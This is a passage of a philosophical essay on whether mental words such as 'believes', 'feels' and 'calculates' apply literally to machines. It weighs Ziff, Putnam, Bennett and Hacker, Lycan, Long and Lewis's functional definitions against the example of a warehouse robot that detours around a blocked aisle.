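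Long replies that we might go on crediting Edward with feelings only because we didn't yet believe him. If he took himself apart in front of us, we might well stop crediting him with some of them. Long also compares the wriggling fly with a battery-powered beetle that crawls realistically over a table. Once we know that it isn't a real beetle, he says, we can't even begin to apply the idea of a mind to its movements. But the toy crawls in the same way whatever happens around it. If it avoided flames and searched for a gap in a fence, we might be less sure, so the example doesn't show that being artificial makes the difference.

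Remark 281 slightly favours Hanfling, because the words in brackets explain resemblance in terms of behaviour. The word "living" does little to help Long, since a thing can resemble a living human being without being alive, as silk flowers resemble living ones. Long and Hanfling also both cite remark 420, in which Wittgenstein tries to imagine that the people around him are automata. Long finds in it a contrast between conscious people and machines. Hanfling stresses how hard Wittgenstein finds it to keep imagining this while people are going about their business, and expects it to be just as hard to think of Edward as an automaton.

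Neither reading settles what to say about the warehouse robot, which doesn't wince, talk or arouse anyone's sympathy. On Hanfling's reading, it fails the test for pain. But it does go round a blocked aisle, like a person who believes the aisle is blocked.

### Brains, and the fallacy of parts and wholes

Bennett, a neuroscientist, and Hacker, a philosopher, aimed their best-known criticism at colleagues who say that the brain knows, decides or believes. They call this the mereological fallacy (mereology is the theory of parts and wholes), because it ascribes to a part of an animal what can be true only of the whole animal. They say it is the person who thinks, not her brain, just as it is the aeroplane that flies, not its engines.

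Daniel Dennett answered in *Philosophy as Naive Anthropology* (2007). By Bennett and Hacker's account, he agrees that brains don't have fully fledged beliefs, but says that parts of them do things similar enough to believing and deciding to justify extending those words to them. A small child can "sort of" believe that her daddy is a doctor, and part of a brain can "sort of" believe that there is an open door ahead. Bennett and Hacker reply that a theory made of such statements can only "sort of" explain anything.

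That is a fair complaint about a theory that stops there. But according to *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism* (Balderas Rosas, 2014), Dennett's method attributes *increasingly simple* psychological properties to the brain. If these properties keep getting simpler, the explanation can end with steps that need no mental words, as the description of the warehouse robot does.

Bennett and Hacker have a better answer about the child. She meets some of the criteria for believing that Daddy is a doctor, because she can say that he is and can point to his office when someone asks where the doctor is. No part of a brain can say or point to anything.

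John Searle objected that the brain is part of a person's body, not of the person, and *Behind the Mereological Fallacy* raises the same doubt. Bennett and Hacker answer that the brain is in any case part of the human being. More importantly for machines, Searle also objected that they confuse what people need in order to talk about mental states with what must be true for those states to exist. People might never have developed a word for pain if nobody had ever shown any, but it doesn't follow that whatever is in pain must be able to show it.

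Bennett and Hacker reply that they are describing only the rules for using the words. They say the rules of tennis are separate from the conditions in which people can play it. Nobody would try to play on the Moon, although the rules don't mention gravity. This clears them of the confusion, but they still have to show that the rules are as they describe them. *The Nonsense View*, a chapter of Figdor's book, argues that Bennett and Hacker's criticism fails by its own standards, and that neuroscientists who know of it don't endorse it. The neuroscientists may all be confused, but if competent speakers keep using a word in a certain way after hearing that this breaks a rule, that is some evidence that they have no such rule.

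The fallacy of parts and wholes doesn't apply to the engineers' report, because the robot isn't part of an animal. Bennett and Hacker say that ascribing mental attributes to computers is a different kind of mistake. They call it a mere manner of speaking to say that a computer remembers or calculates, because computers cannot do what calculating literally requires. If that is right, "the computer is calculating" is literally false, so here they seem closer to the metaphor view than to the nonsense view.

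Some of Bennett and Hacker's reasons for denying that brains have beliefs even support the view that the robot has them. They say that if a child sees the cat run under the sofa and toddles over to look for it, we can say she thinks it is there. A brain can't toddle, look under a sofa, or look nonplussed when there is no cat. The robot can't look nonplussed either, but it can travel, scan an aisle and correct its map when the aisle turns out to be clear. Bennett and Hacker also deny that brains use maps, partly because using a map means finding one's way by it and brains don't go anywhere. The robot does find its way by its map. They could reply that it doesn't *read* the map and doesn't really *behave*, but they would need a new reason for saying so.

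### Animals, infants and the range of a word

People learn "believes" and "wants" largely from human examples, but that doesn't mean the words apply only to humans. We learn "round" from balls and plates, and the word is also true of the Moon. But it can't be five o'clock on the sun, because the time of day depends on a place from which the sun is seen to rise and set. To show that "believes" is more like "five o'clock" than like "round", a supporter of the argument has to identify something that belief requires and every machine lacks.

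The four activities in the second premise don't seem to be required for mental words to apply. A cat can want to go out, and a ten-month-old baby can expect a toy to reappear from behind a cushion, though neither can avow anything, give reasons or deserve blame. A supporter might reply that the baby will one day do all of this, but the cat never will.

She could more plausibly say that only part of the role is necessary, but then she has to say which part. If it is sympathy, cats and babies qualify and the robot doesn't. Sympathy is obviously connected with "is in pain", because we respond to pain by comforting or helping. It has much less to do with "believes that the aisle is blocked", which we can say of someone we dislike or of a chess opponent we hope to beat.

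Other parts of the role carry over to the robot. Saying that Ana believes the shop is shut lets us predict that she won't go there, explain why she went elsewhere, and correct her if she is wrong. The engineers likewise expect the robot to avoid aisle 7, explain its detour by its belief, and say that it is wrong about the plastic film. So the third premise, as it stands, is false of "believes", though it may be close to true of "is in pain" or "is sorry".

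Tiuninas shows that someone can accept the first premise and reject the conclusion. He considers the old joke about whether submarines can swim. Things that swim usually propel themselves and intend to go where they are going, but a submarine only propels itself. If we agreed to say that it swims, we would settle a convention without discovering anything about submarines. He thinks that "conscious" and "intelligent" are vague in the same way, and that calling an AI system conscious would be a choice about usage, not an error or nonsense.

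This seems too quick when applied to belief. Speakers can choose how to use "believes" in a doubtful case, but once they have chosen, whether the robot meets the standard is no longer up to them. Agreeing on a convention also doesn't show that the word has kept its meaning. In the *Blue Book*, Wittgenstein imagines people adopting a new convention of calling painless tooth decay "unconscious toothache". He sees nothing wrong with that, but warns that the phrase can make it look as though someone has discovered a surprising kind of toothache.

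### Calculators

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a "computer" was usually a person who did sums for a living. "Calculate" also described something people did, so if a word loses its meaning when taken out of its human role, "calculate" should have lost its meaning when people began applying it to machines.

In *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, Hauser and Rapaport (2005) debate an argument that Hauser, a philosopher, presented in 1991: calculating is thinking, and his pocket calculator, Cal, calculates, so Cal thinks. Hauser's main defence is that we must apply any standard that disqualifies Cal to people as well. He answers the objection that Cal isn't conscious by saying that if consciousness were our test for thinking, we could never tell whether anyone else was thinking, and we plainly can.

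Hauser also considers the objection that Cal's numerals mean something to us but nothing to Cal. The philosopher Fred Dretske had argued that a person's word "dog" is about dogs because of causal links with the sight and sound of real ones, which a computer's stored symbol lacks. Hauser replies that people blind from birth can talk about red, and that nobody sees or hears numbers. He suggests that if Cal needs some link with the world, it can count its own key presses. Rapaport, a computer scientist, points out that a pocket calculator can't count its key presses. He proposes instead that Cal links the numerals on its buttons and display with internal states that serve as its numbers, and runs the right procedures on them.

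Rapaport agrees that Cal calculates. But he says "thinking" can mean anything from having a single mental ability to having most of them, and that Cal thinks only in the first, unexciting sense. Hauser answers that Lake Michigan contains far more water than a glass does, yet both contain water in the same sense. This is a good reply, since a word doesn't change its meaning when it applies to a larger amount.

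Hauser's argument works only if one sense of "calculates" makes both his premises true, and it is not clear that any does. Bennett and Hacker say that to calculate literally, one must grasp concepts, know the rules one follows and understand the operations. Calculating in that sense is certainly thinking, but it is doubtful that Cal does it. If the word covers anything that reaches the answer by a suitable procedure, Cal calculates, but it is no longer obvious that all calculating is thinking. Hauser would say that Cal and a person who follow the same procedure are calculating in the same sense, but a person can follow a procedure with or without understanding it.

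The word "calculates" is also a problem for Bennett and Hacker's account. They treat "the computer is calculating" as a manner of speaking, much like the joke that a slow computer is thinking things over. But a customer whose new calculator doesn't calculate can demand her money back, and the shop can't reply that the word on the box was only a manner of speaking. "The clerk and the machine both calculated the tax, and they got different answers" is also an ordinary sentence, whereas "the athlete and the engine are both running" sounds like a joke. So "calculates" seems to be literal when applied to machines, and to share at least some of its meaning with the human use.

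Even Rapaport's unexciting sense of "thinking" has limits. He discusses an example attributed to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, a "calculator" that is just a piece of cardboard with "2 + 3 =" on one side and "5" on the other. He suspects that thinking ends somewhere between devices that carry out a procedure and objects that merely have text on them.

The word "believes" might not extend to machines the way "calculates" did. We can check a sum without asking what the clerk understood, which probably made it easy to apply "calculates" to machines that produce the same sums. Believing has no comparable product that we could check instead of the believer. Still, "calculates" shows that a word once used only of humans can make sense when applied to machines, and that it may then be hard to say whether its meaning has changed.

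### Two ways to dislodge a word

Someone who accepts the argument might say that applying mental words to machines takes those words out of human discourse. This could mean that "believes" loses its meaning when applied to a machine but keeps it in "Ana believes that the shop is shut". Or it could mean that if people constantly apply the word to machines, it gradually loses its meaning even when they apply it to Ana.

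To show that "believes" has no meaning when applied to machines, she would need to find that competent speakers can't say what would count for or against the engineers' report, or what would follow from it, but the engineers can say both. She would have a better chance with "the robot is ashamed of its detour", because two engineers who disagreed about it might not be able to say what they disagreed about.

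Showing that the word has *changed* its meaning when applied to machines is harder. Ana can tell us why she thinks the shop is shut, while the robot has only a log, but a baby can't tell us why it expects a toy to reappear either, and few people conclude that "expects" has a special meaning for babies. A supporter of the argument would have to find an inference that speakers draw about people and animals but not about robots, and show that the difference comes from what speakers mean by the word rather than from what they think robots are like.

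The claim that the human meaning is wearing away needs historical evidence about how people talk to one another. Such evidence might show that people ask for reasons less often than they used to when someone says "I believe", or that they are less willing to take a person's word for what she intends or to hold her to it. Researchers would have to compare usage before and after talk of machine beliefs became common, check whether it changed most among the people who talk about machine beliefs most, and rule out other causes. Sandis and Harper's observation that people casually credit basic machines with thought isn't such evidence, because it concerns only what people say about machines.

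We also can't assume that frequent use for machines has this effect. "Computer" has almost entirely lost its human meaning, but machines had also taken over the job it named. "Calculate" has been just as common in talk about machines, and we still naturally say that an accountant calculated the tax. Long says that people who live alongside sophisticated androids might enlarge their concept of a mind to include them, though he doesn't think they would have to. If we did this, "believes" would apply to more things, but we could still ask Ana for her reasons and hold her to her word as we do now.

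## Ziff's rule that only living things can feel

The philosopher Paul Ziff thought that mental words require life, which every machine lacks. In *The Feelings of Robots*, a short paper in the journal *Analysis* in January 1959, he argued that only living creatures can literally have feelings. He said that robots are mechanisms, not organisms, and that they can break down but can't die.

As Long explains in *Why Life is Necessary for Mind*, Ziff's claim is about words. Ziff held that the subject of "feels tired" must be an expression for a living creature. A robot isn't alive, so "the robot feels tired" contradicts itself if the speaker means it literally. Ziff didn't mean that a robot with feelings would be too complicated or expensive to build. Okamoto (2018), in *"The Feeling of Robots" debate*, points out that Ziff's argument doesn't depend on any particular technology. Better robots therefore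 can't refute it unless they are alive.

Mays had relied on the definition of "machine". Ziff's rule concerns mental words such as "feel", so calling the robot an artefact instead of a machine doesn't avoid the rule.

Long compares saying that a robot has feelings with saying that a stone or the number 17 has them, and says that the claim makes no sense for the number. But if "the robot feels tired" is a contradiction, it is false rather than senseless, and the robot does *not* feel tired. Ziff also allowed that people could say such things without meaning them literally, so his position is closer to the metaphor view than to the nonsense view.

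Ziff applied the rule to much more than feelings. He said that robots may calculate but won't literally reason, may take things but won't borrow them, and may voice apologies but won't make any. He also denied that they could have intentions or purposes.

The contrasts are convincing, but life doesn't seem to explain them. Suppose the warehouse robot takes a bin from another robot's shelf and later puts it back. It hasn't borrowed the bin, because borrowing something means owing its return, and the robot can't owe anybody anything. But a company can borrow without being alive. If Acme Corporation borrows two million pounds from a bank, the company owes the money, not the employee who signed the form. Ziff could answer that a company borrows only because living people act for it. But then the rule would no longer require the subject of the sentence to be alive, only that there be living people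 somewhere in the background, and the robot has those too.

### What the maker decided

Ziff also had an argument that doesn't depend on a rule about words. He said that what a robot does depends on "the whim of the man who makes it". An engineer could build a robot that acts tired after lifting a feather, or one that cries out in pain when someone strokes it. We would learn nothing from that behaviour about how the robot felt. Ziff concluded that there are no psychological truths about robots, only about their makers. Long adds that we would learn no more from more appropriate reactions, because a robot that cries out when someone burns it still does so only because its designers arranged it.

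In *Robots*, Hilary Putnam (1964) answers two arguments of this kind. According to one, a robot is like a gramophone record, and when we laugh at its joke we are really appreciating the programmer's wit. Putnam replies that this ignores robots that learn. If a robot starts out as helpless as a baby, grows up among people and one day makes a joke, its programmer invented a system that could produce jokes but did not invent that joke.

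The other argument is that a robot has no character of its own, because somebody could reprogram it. Putnam answers that if a brain operation turned a criminal into a good citizen who could still learn and change, the surgeon wouldn't have created a monster. He also points out that people just happen not to be artefacts whose makers planned everything they say. If we discovered that we were, we surely wouldn't conclude that we had never been conscious.

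The warehouse robot learns very little, but it still poses a problem for Ziff's claim about makers. Its engineers wrote the program months before anyone hung plastic film across aisle 7, and they may all be asleep when the scanner detects it. Perhaps nothing believes that the aisle is blocked, but if something does, it isn't one of the engineers. So the report that the robot believes it can't be a roundabout way of saying what the engineers believe.

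A machine can behave in ways its makers didn't foresee without having a mind. Long imagines a household robot, meant to be cheerful and obedient, that becomes rude and stops responding when someone asks it to serve drinks at a party. A circuit fault would explain the change just as well as the resentment its owners may suspect.

### A flower made of gears

J. J. C. Smart's *Professor Ziff on robots* (1959) and Ninian Smart's *Robots Incorporated* are replies to Ziff published in the same volume of *Analysis*. Putnam replies to a version of the argument that Ziff put to him in conversation, and warns that Ziff may not have held it in exactly this form.

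Ziff's argument starts from the claim that only living things can be conscious, which Putnam accepts. Ziff then claims that we don't go by behaviour when we decide whether something is alive. Suppose a gardener takes apart something that looks and grows like a flower, and finds gears, tiny furnaces and vacuum tubes. She will say "what a clever mechanism", not "what an unusual plant". Ziff concludes that structure decides whether a thing is alive, so a robot with the wrong structure is neither alive nor conscious, however it behaves.

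Putnam objects that plants are a special case. A plant hardly does anything, so we naturally judge it by its structure. We give much more weight to behaviour, and to how a thing's psychology organises that behaviour, when the thing looks and acts like an animal, especially a human being.

Putnam then compares two artefacts with the same psychology, purpose and amount of programming, one made of hardware and the other of soft stuff like protoplasm. Ziff might have to say that the soft one is alive and conscious while the hard one is a mere machine. Putnam doubts that the meaning of "alive" requires this, and expects many other English speakers to agree. He thinks our criteria for "alive" conflict when we apply them to robots, which is why some people find it obvious that a robot is a machine and others find it equally obvious that it is a form of artificial life.

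A defender of Ziff can remove the conflict by using a biologist's criteria for life, which Long lists as cells, nutrition, excretion, growth, reproduction, and DNA and RNA. By that standard the hard artefact clearly isn't alive. But people called each other tired for thousands of years before anyone knew about cells or DNA, so cells and DNA can't be part of what "tired" means, even if everything that gets tired has them.

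### Can people imagine a contradiction?

Putnam's final objection is that if Ziff were right, nobody could imagine a robot that thinks, falls in love or hates humans, just as nobody can imagine a married bachelor. But most people seem able to imagine such robots. Putnam concludes that calling a robot alive may be false, but isn't a contradiction.

This doesn't follow, because people can also seem to imagine impossible things. For example, it is easy to picture a man who shaves all and only the men in his village who don't shave themselves, because the picture leaves out whether he shaves himself. There can't be such a man, since he would have to shave himself if he didn't, and couldn't if he did.

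The same may be true of the robot. Discussing a different argument, Putnam says that when he imagines being a conscious robot, he imagines looking down and seeing bright metal feet. A human being who mistakenly thought he was a robot would experience the same thing. Putnam also says that being able to picture something doesn't guarantee that a sentence about it is either true or false.

Imagined cases are better evidence about usage. If English has the rule Ziff said it has, competent speakers should notice when someone breaks it. But Long mentions Tik-Tok, a mechanical man in L. Frank Baum's *Ozma of Oz*, who isn't alive but can think and speak when somebody winds him up. Children follow the story without wondering whether "think" has a special sense in it, whereas a story about a married bachelor would puzzle them until somebody explained what "bachelor" meant there.

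The rule might still hold for some mental words. In *2001*, Arthur C. Clarke writes that the computer Hal could think by any sensible definition of the word. But he writes that the huge alien structure near Saturn would have felt excitement if it had been alive. One novelist's choice of words proves little, but Huebner's participants made a similar distinction when they said that a robot had beliefs but not that it felt happy.

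Some evidence also favors Ziff's view. Lycan, who rejects that view, says in *Qualitative Experience in Machines* (1998) that he has found young children always resist treating computers as people, on the grounds that computers aren't alive. The children may be following Ziff's rule, or they may just believe that only living things have minds, as they believe that only birds have feathers.

### Needs of its own

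Long defends Ziff's conclusion by explaining what being alive contributes to having a mind. In his view, behaviour has psychological significance only if the subject's own needs and interests explain it. An animal, for example, looks for food because it needs to eat and runs away because something might hurt it.

Long thinks that robots have no such needs. If the parts on an assembly line are out of position, a welding robot may try the same joint again and again, but the frustrated intention belongs to the people running the line. The things a Mars probe looks for interest its makers, not the probe. Engineers can design a robot to recharge itself and to become aggressive if anything gets in its way, but whether it keeps running matters to them, not to the robot. They can also make it scream and run from a dog, though Long asks what point fear would have for something that can't suffer or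 die.

Long finds support in the philosopher Jay Rosenberg, who thought machines could be rational. Rosenberg considered ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out key words in what people typed and building replies from them. He said the trouble with ELIZA was that it didn't care about anything, because computers don't *yet* have needs or goals. Long doubts that anything lifeless could ever have them.

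This argument goes beyond the claim about which subjects can go with "feels tired", and it has two premises. The first is that a thing has a mind only if its own needs and interests explain what it does, and the second is that only living things have needs and interests of their own. The first might be part of what mental words mean, but the second is about the world, and people who use all the words in the same way can disagree about it, as Long and Rosenberg seem to do. If Long is right, the engineers say something false when they say the robot believes the aisle is blocked, but they don't contradict themselves.

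It is also hard to say what makes a purpose a thing's own. According to Long, Lycan thinks it makes no difference whether purposes arise naturally or come from a designer. Long replies that a robot's purposes ultimately come from other minds. But he makes an exception for Hubert, an exact copy of an existing person that Lycan imagines scientists building from synthetic human cells. Long agrees that Hubert would have a mind of his own, as long as the cells form an organism that grows and develops.

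So the maker's purposes can't be what disqualifies a robot. Farmers bred sheepdogs to serve farmers, and a sheepdog still wants to herd sheep. The more important difference may be what happens when needs go unmet. An animal that runs out of food dies, and no later meal will revive it. When the warehouse robot's battery goes flat, the robot can stand in a corner for a year and work as before once it is recharged.

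### Treating people and machines alike

Michael Scriven, another philosopher, argued in 1953 that consciousness requires life, but later changed his mind. According to Long, Scriven suggested building a robot that couldn't say anything false, letting it learn about feelings from great literature, and asking whether it had any. But to make sure that the robot never spoke falsely about its feelings, the engineers would already need to know whether it had them.

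Lycan claims, without relying on an honest robot, that every objection to machines having experiences applies equally to human beings. His example is Harry, an android who looks human, behaves in any situation as a human being might, and processes information in much the way we do, but with different hardware. We judge that other people have experiences from how they behave, without checking what is inside them. Harry's behavior provides the same evidence, so Lycan thinks that anyone who denies that Harry has experiences must find something to outweigh it.

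Long objects that Harry's behaviour may not be the same in the way that matters, since an actor can show grief without feeling it. But we know actors are acting partly because they stop when the play ends. If someone showed grief for years, at home as well as on stage, and whenever a bereaved person would, we would have little reason to call it acting.

Lycan considers whether the fact that Harry isn't alive could outweigh the evidence. He says this depends on what "alive" means. A machine could move by itself, grow, regulate itself and reproduce. It probably couldn't metabolise or consist of protein, but Lycan sees no reason why either should matter to experience. Long's argument suggests that metabolism could matter, because a creature that must eat or die has something at stake. This might help explain why creatures feel hunger or fear, but it has no obvious connection with believing that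 Paris is in France.

Lycan also describes a woman called Henrietta. Surgeons replace all her neurons with tiny devices, a few at a time. She behaves as before and says that her inner life is as rich as ever. Lycan says that if she is no longer alive, we ought to hold a funeral, and we could ask her which hymns she would like. Long would count her as a living organism if the surgeons replaced only her nervous system. But if they replaced her whole body, he thinks the result would be an android giving out-of-date reports of Henrietta's feelings.

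Her reports can't settle this, because devices that do what her neurons did would produce the same reports either way. But the case is awkward for Ziff's rule, which implies that at some point in the surgery "Henrietta feels tired" would turn from an ordinary remark into a contradiction, although she sounded the same and nobody had changed how they used the words.

### What the warehouse robot can and can't do

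Lycan's argument from behaviour doesn't apply to the warehouse robot, whose behaviour doesn't give the kind of evidence of experience that a human's does. When its battery is low and its motors slow down, an engineer might say it feels tired. Ziff is right that this isn't literally true, but we don't need his rule to see that, because nobody at the firm thinks the robot feels anything.

Long's argument works best against saying that the robot *wants* to deliver the bins, because the robot loses nothing if they don't arrive, even though the firm may lose a customer.

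Ziff would let the engineers say that the robot calculates its route, but not that it reasons about the route. Long similarly accepts that a Mars probe can calculate and choose the best strategy for its task, but not that it can reason in pursuit of its own purposes. If reasoning requires such purposes, the warehouse robot doesn't reason. If imagining the detour means picturing it, Ziff's rule adds nothing, because picturing already requires experience. If it means simulating the detour, the robot needn't be alive to do it, just as a computer needn't be alive to simulate the weather.

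The intention to go round by aisle 9 is harder to classify. The purpose of the trip is the firm's, but nobody at the firm chose aisle 9 or knows about the detour. So either the robot intends to take that route or nobody does. Long would say that nobody does. This isn't absurd, since a river goes round a rock without anyone intending it to, but the robot, unlike a river, compares routes before it sets off.

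The case against "believes" is even weaker. Saying that something believes aisle 7 is blocked doesn't imply that it needs or cares about anything. Long's best reply would be that beliefs explain what a subject does only in combination with what it wants, and the robot wants nothing. But the robot has a destination, and its map entry affects how it gets there. We can't find out whether belief requires more than that by asking whether the robot is alive, because the answer depends on what belief is.

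## Introspection, theory or decision: Putnam's robots

What belief requires depends partly on how the word "believes" gets its meaning. Each of us may learn it by noticing our own beliefs, or it may get its meaning from an unstated theory of the mind that everyone shares. Or its meaning may leave the case of robots open until people decide how to treat them. Putnam considers all three possibilities in the 1964 paper that contains his reply to Ziff, and he chooses the last. He says that he is really interested in how we should talk about human beings, and that robots are useful as a borderline case.

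### Oscar

Putnam imagines a community of robots that speak English and construct theories, but start out knowing no more about their own insides than the ancient Greeks knew about the nervous system. Oscar, one of these robots, is psychologically isomorphic to a human being, which means that he obeys the same psychological laws. Two sisters can obey the same laws and still behave differently, because the laws give only probabilities and people differ in the quantities that appear in the laws. A robot could be isomorphic to a person even if it had electronic switches where she has neurons. Suppose a table listed, for each state she might be in and each input she might receive, how likely she is to go into each other state and to do each thing she might do. Any robot with the same table would be isomorphic to her.

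Even a simple machine can obey *some* psychological laws. Putnam mentions Claude Shannon's mechanical mice, which modelled a theory of conditioning but which nobody thought were conscious. The warehouse robot has a psychology in this sense, but it isn't psychologically isomorphic to any person.

When Oscar looks at a tomato, a switch inside him called flip-flop 72 turns on, and he says that the tomato looks red. Putnam writes that Oscar has the "sensation" of red, in what he calls "raised-eyebrow" quotes. The quotes mean that Oscar's state does for him what the sensation of red does for a human, but they leave open whether it is a sensation. Without them, Putnam would be assuming that the literalist is right before considering any arguments.

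Kurt Baier objected that a person says "it looks red" because she *knows* that she is having the sensation, while a robot's internal state merely causes it to produce the words. Putnam replies that Oscar speaks partly because he "knows" that he has the "sensation". Oscar has a further state that does what knowing does in us, so he can answer questions about the shade if he "wants" to. He can do this without having heard of flip-flop 72, just as we can say how things look without having heard of neurons. So Baier hasn't found a difference in how the states work, though Putnam's reply doesn't show that Oscar literally knows anything, since "knows" is also in quotation marks.

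Putnam adds that robots with the same psychology but different physical constitutions could all mean the same thing by "sensation of red". If he is right, a difference in materials isn't enough to change a word's meaning.

### Learning the word from one's own case

A natural view is that I know what "pain" means because I have been in pain, and that when I say Oscar is in pain, I mean that he has the same thing. On this view, the sentence about Oscar makes sense and is either true or false, but we could never find out which, because he would behave the same way in either case.

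Putnam objects that the same doubt would then arise about other people. I would have to argue that they resemble me in other ways and so probably feel pain too. Scientists treat an argument from analogy as weak unless they can check its conclusion independently, which is impossible here. Most of us are far more certain that other people feel pain than such an argument could justify.

His example of a sentence that makes sense but is neither true nor false is "the present King of France is bald", since France has no king. (Bertrand Russell's analysis makes it false, but Putnam regards that as a convention we could adopt, not as what the English sentence already means.)

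Putnam's main objection is a story in which Oscar's robot community builds machines, calls them ROBOTS and regards them as mere machines. A robot philosopher wonders whether ROBOTS have "sensations". He is sure he knows what the word means from his own case, and he can easily picture being a ROBOT. He concludes that ROBOTS may or may not have "sensations", and that no robot will ever know. Putnam thinks we can see that this is a mistake. The robot philosopher has a full physical and psychological description of the ROBOTS, and we have no reason to believe that it leaves out a property. Putnam then suggests that we stand to robots exactly as robots stand to ROBOTS.

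A defender of the own-case account can reply that the story helps Putnam only if robots have no sensations. If they do have them, the robot philosopher's question about ROBOTS is a good one. If they don't, his question may be empty, but hers isn't, because she has felt pain and he hasn't. The robot philosopher would say the same about himself, as Putnam could point out, but that doesn't make her claim false. The story does show that being convinced there is a further question is poor evidence that there is one, since the robot philosopher would defend his question with equal conviction.

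The own-case account is much less plausible for "believes" than for "pain". Ana still believes what she does about Paris during a dreamless sleep, so her belief needn't come with any feeling that she could have noticed and named. People also discover what they believe from what they do. A man who says the ice on the pond will hold him, but walks round the pond every morning, may come to realise that he doesn't believe it. If "believes" doesn't get its meaning from a private experience, we can't deny that the warehouse robot has beliefs on the grounds that it has no private experiences.

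### Defining the words by a theory

Insults tend to make people angry, and angry people tend to be aggressive unless they have strong reasons to control themselves. Some philosophers hold that such commonplaces form an implicit theory, and that "angry" means being in the state the theory describes. If so, the word has the same sense for the robot Oscar as for us, because the same theory is true of him.

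The philosopher David Lewis made this idea precise, using a technique of Frank Ramsey's. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis 1972), he illustrates it with a detective addressing the guests at a country house. The detective says that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room. The guests have never heard these names, but they can follow the story because it gives each name a role. The detective could also have told it without the names, beginning "There are three people such that...", and this version is called the Ramsey sentence of his theory. If the guests learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did all these things, and that no other three people did, they have to conclude, rather than decide, that X is Plum.

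Lewis treats mental words like the detective's names. We collect the commonplaces about how mental states, stimuli and behaviour affect one another, join them into one long sentence, and replace each mental expression with a variable. Call the result T. Then:

*x* believes that *p* if and only if there are states *s*₁, ..., *s*ₙ in *x* such that T(*s*₁, ..., *s*ₙ), and *x* is in *s*ₖ.

Here *s*ₖ is the variable that replaced "believes that *p*". Lewis also requires that only one set of states fits, just as only one trio fits the detective's story. The formula defines belief by its functional role, meaning its causal relations to inputs, behaviour and other states.

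We can try a small version of the theory on the warehouse robot. Here *p* is the proposition that aisle 7 is blocked, and each platitude is a claim about what *normally* happens.

1. A subject that sees that aisle 7 is blocked comes to believe that it is.
2. The belief lasts after the subject looks away, until the subject finds the aisle clear.
3. A subject that wants to reach a place, and believes that aisle 7 is blocked, comes to intend to go another way.
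4. A subject that intends to take a route moves along it.
5. A subject that finds its intended route blocked drops the intention and forms another.

We can replace each mental description with a letter: *s* for seeing that the aisle is blocked, *b* for believing that it is blocked, *d* for wanting to reach the place, and *i* for intending to take a particular route. The third platitude then becomes "A subject in *d* and *b* normally goes into *i*", which contains no mental words. The robot believes that aisle 7 is blocked if it has four states related as the platitudes describe and is in the one that corresponds to *b*.

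The robot has such states. Detecting a surface across the aisle (*s*) produces the map entry "blocked" (*b*), which remains until another scan finds the aisle clear. That entry and the stored destination (*d*) together lead the planner to store a new route through aisle 9 (*i*), which controls the motors. If the scanner then detected a surface across aisle 9, the planner would replace the route. All five platitudes are true of these states, so by this theory the engineers' report is literally true, and "believes" means the same in it as in a report about Ana.

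"Moves along it" need only mean that the robot's wheels carry it down the aisle. The phrase need not bring back mental notions, even though people usually move along a route on purpose. Lewis (1994), in *Reduction of Mind*, discusses the similar case of kicking a ball to a team-mate. We can describe the kick by what the movement would bring about in normal surroundings, and that description could also fit a mindless contraption.

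### When the theory grows

Five platitudes are very few. People also know that believers talk, so we might add a sixth: a subject that believes aisle 7 is blocked says so when asked. The robot sends its code to the other robots, but nobody can ask it anything. Since T is one long conjunction, a single false platitude makes all of it false, so the robot no longer counts as believing anything, and neither does a cat. If we write instead that a subject *that can talk* says so when asked, the robot and the cat both pass, because the platitude doesn't apply to subjects that can't talk. The verdict on the robot has then changed twice without any change in the robot.

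Platitudes about feeling cause more trouble. Suppose we add that a subject that wants to reach a place is pleased to get there. When our robot arrives, its program only clears the destination. But the engineers could add a counter that goes up at each arrival and makes the planner favour the routes that raised it. If the theory includes only causes and effects of this sort, the counter might qualify as pleasure, which hardly anyone would accept. We could rule it out by adding that being pleased feels good. But if that platitude is part of T, and nothing feels good to the robot, then T is false of the robot, which no longer qualifies as having beliefs or pleasure.

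Lewis doesn't apply the formula so strictly. If the detective says that Y went to the attic at 11:17 when it was 11:37, the names still refer to the culprits, because the story is nearly true of them. In 1994, Lewis says that a mental name can likewise apply to a state that fits it imperfectly but well enough, and that speakers have never settled how close the fit must be. A machine that satisfies the first five platitudes and fails the later ones could easily be one of the unsettled cases.

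We can also leave feeling out of the definition of belief. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar identifies cognitive properties, such as believing that voles are mammals, with properties a brain has because of how its outputs depend on its inputs. He thinks conscious experience accompanies these properties only by a law of nature. Someone who holds this view can accept that pleasure feels good without making feeling a condition of belief. This seems the better choice for "believes", since speakers can apparently say that the robot believes something while denying that it is conscious.

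But the robot's belief still depends on the robot having something that counts as a want, because the definition introduces belief and wanting together. Long would say that a stored destination isn't a want, since the robot has nothing to lose by not arriving. To use that against the definition, he would have to show that having something to lose is part of what everybody knows about wanting. But Ana can want a stranger's team to win even though she has nothing to lose.

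### Reports and hypotheses

Putnam rejects the view that ordinary mental words such as "pain" and "angry" are terms of a theory. He does allow that a robot and a human being might show "repression" in exactly the same sense, because psychologists introduced that word as part of a theory.

He compares them with "phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought burning things released. Anyone who says that a log contains phlogiston is committed to the laws that go with it. If "pain" worked like this, "I'm in pain" would be partly a hypothesis about how people behave, and studies of other people could refute it. Someone with a burnt finger could then reasonably say "I think that I have a severe pain, but I'm not sure", which Putnam finds absurd.

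A functionalist can answer that defining a state doesn't settle how we find out that we are in it. A refrigerator is something that keeps food cold, but a cook can tell from the hum that hers is running, without inferring it from a theory of refrigeration. Similarly, people could report their pains directly and with great confidence, even if a state is pain because of what it does.

That leaves the possibility that the whole theory is false. Putnam thinks we can't make sense of the suggestion that pain has never existed. Lewis allows that the name of a mental state would refer to nothing if no state came close to playing its role, but he doesn't think we should take that possibility seriously. His platitudes are claims like "injuries tend to hurt", and it would take extraordinary evidence to persuade anyone that they were all badly wrong.

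The objection is weaker for belief than for pain, because someone can sensibly say, "I thought I believed him, but I'm not sure I did."

Lewis also answers Putnam's 1962 objection that, on this account, the terms of a false theory would be meaningless. He says that "the moon of Venus" doesn't name anything but isn't meaningless, because we know what it would name if Venus had a moon. So even if nothing in the robot is close enough to a belief, the engineers' report is false rather than senseless. The theory account is therefore incompatible with the view that their report is nonsense.

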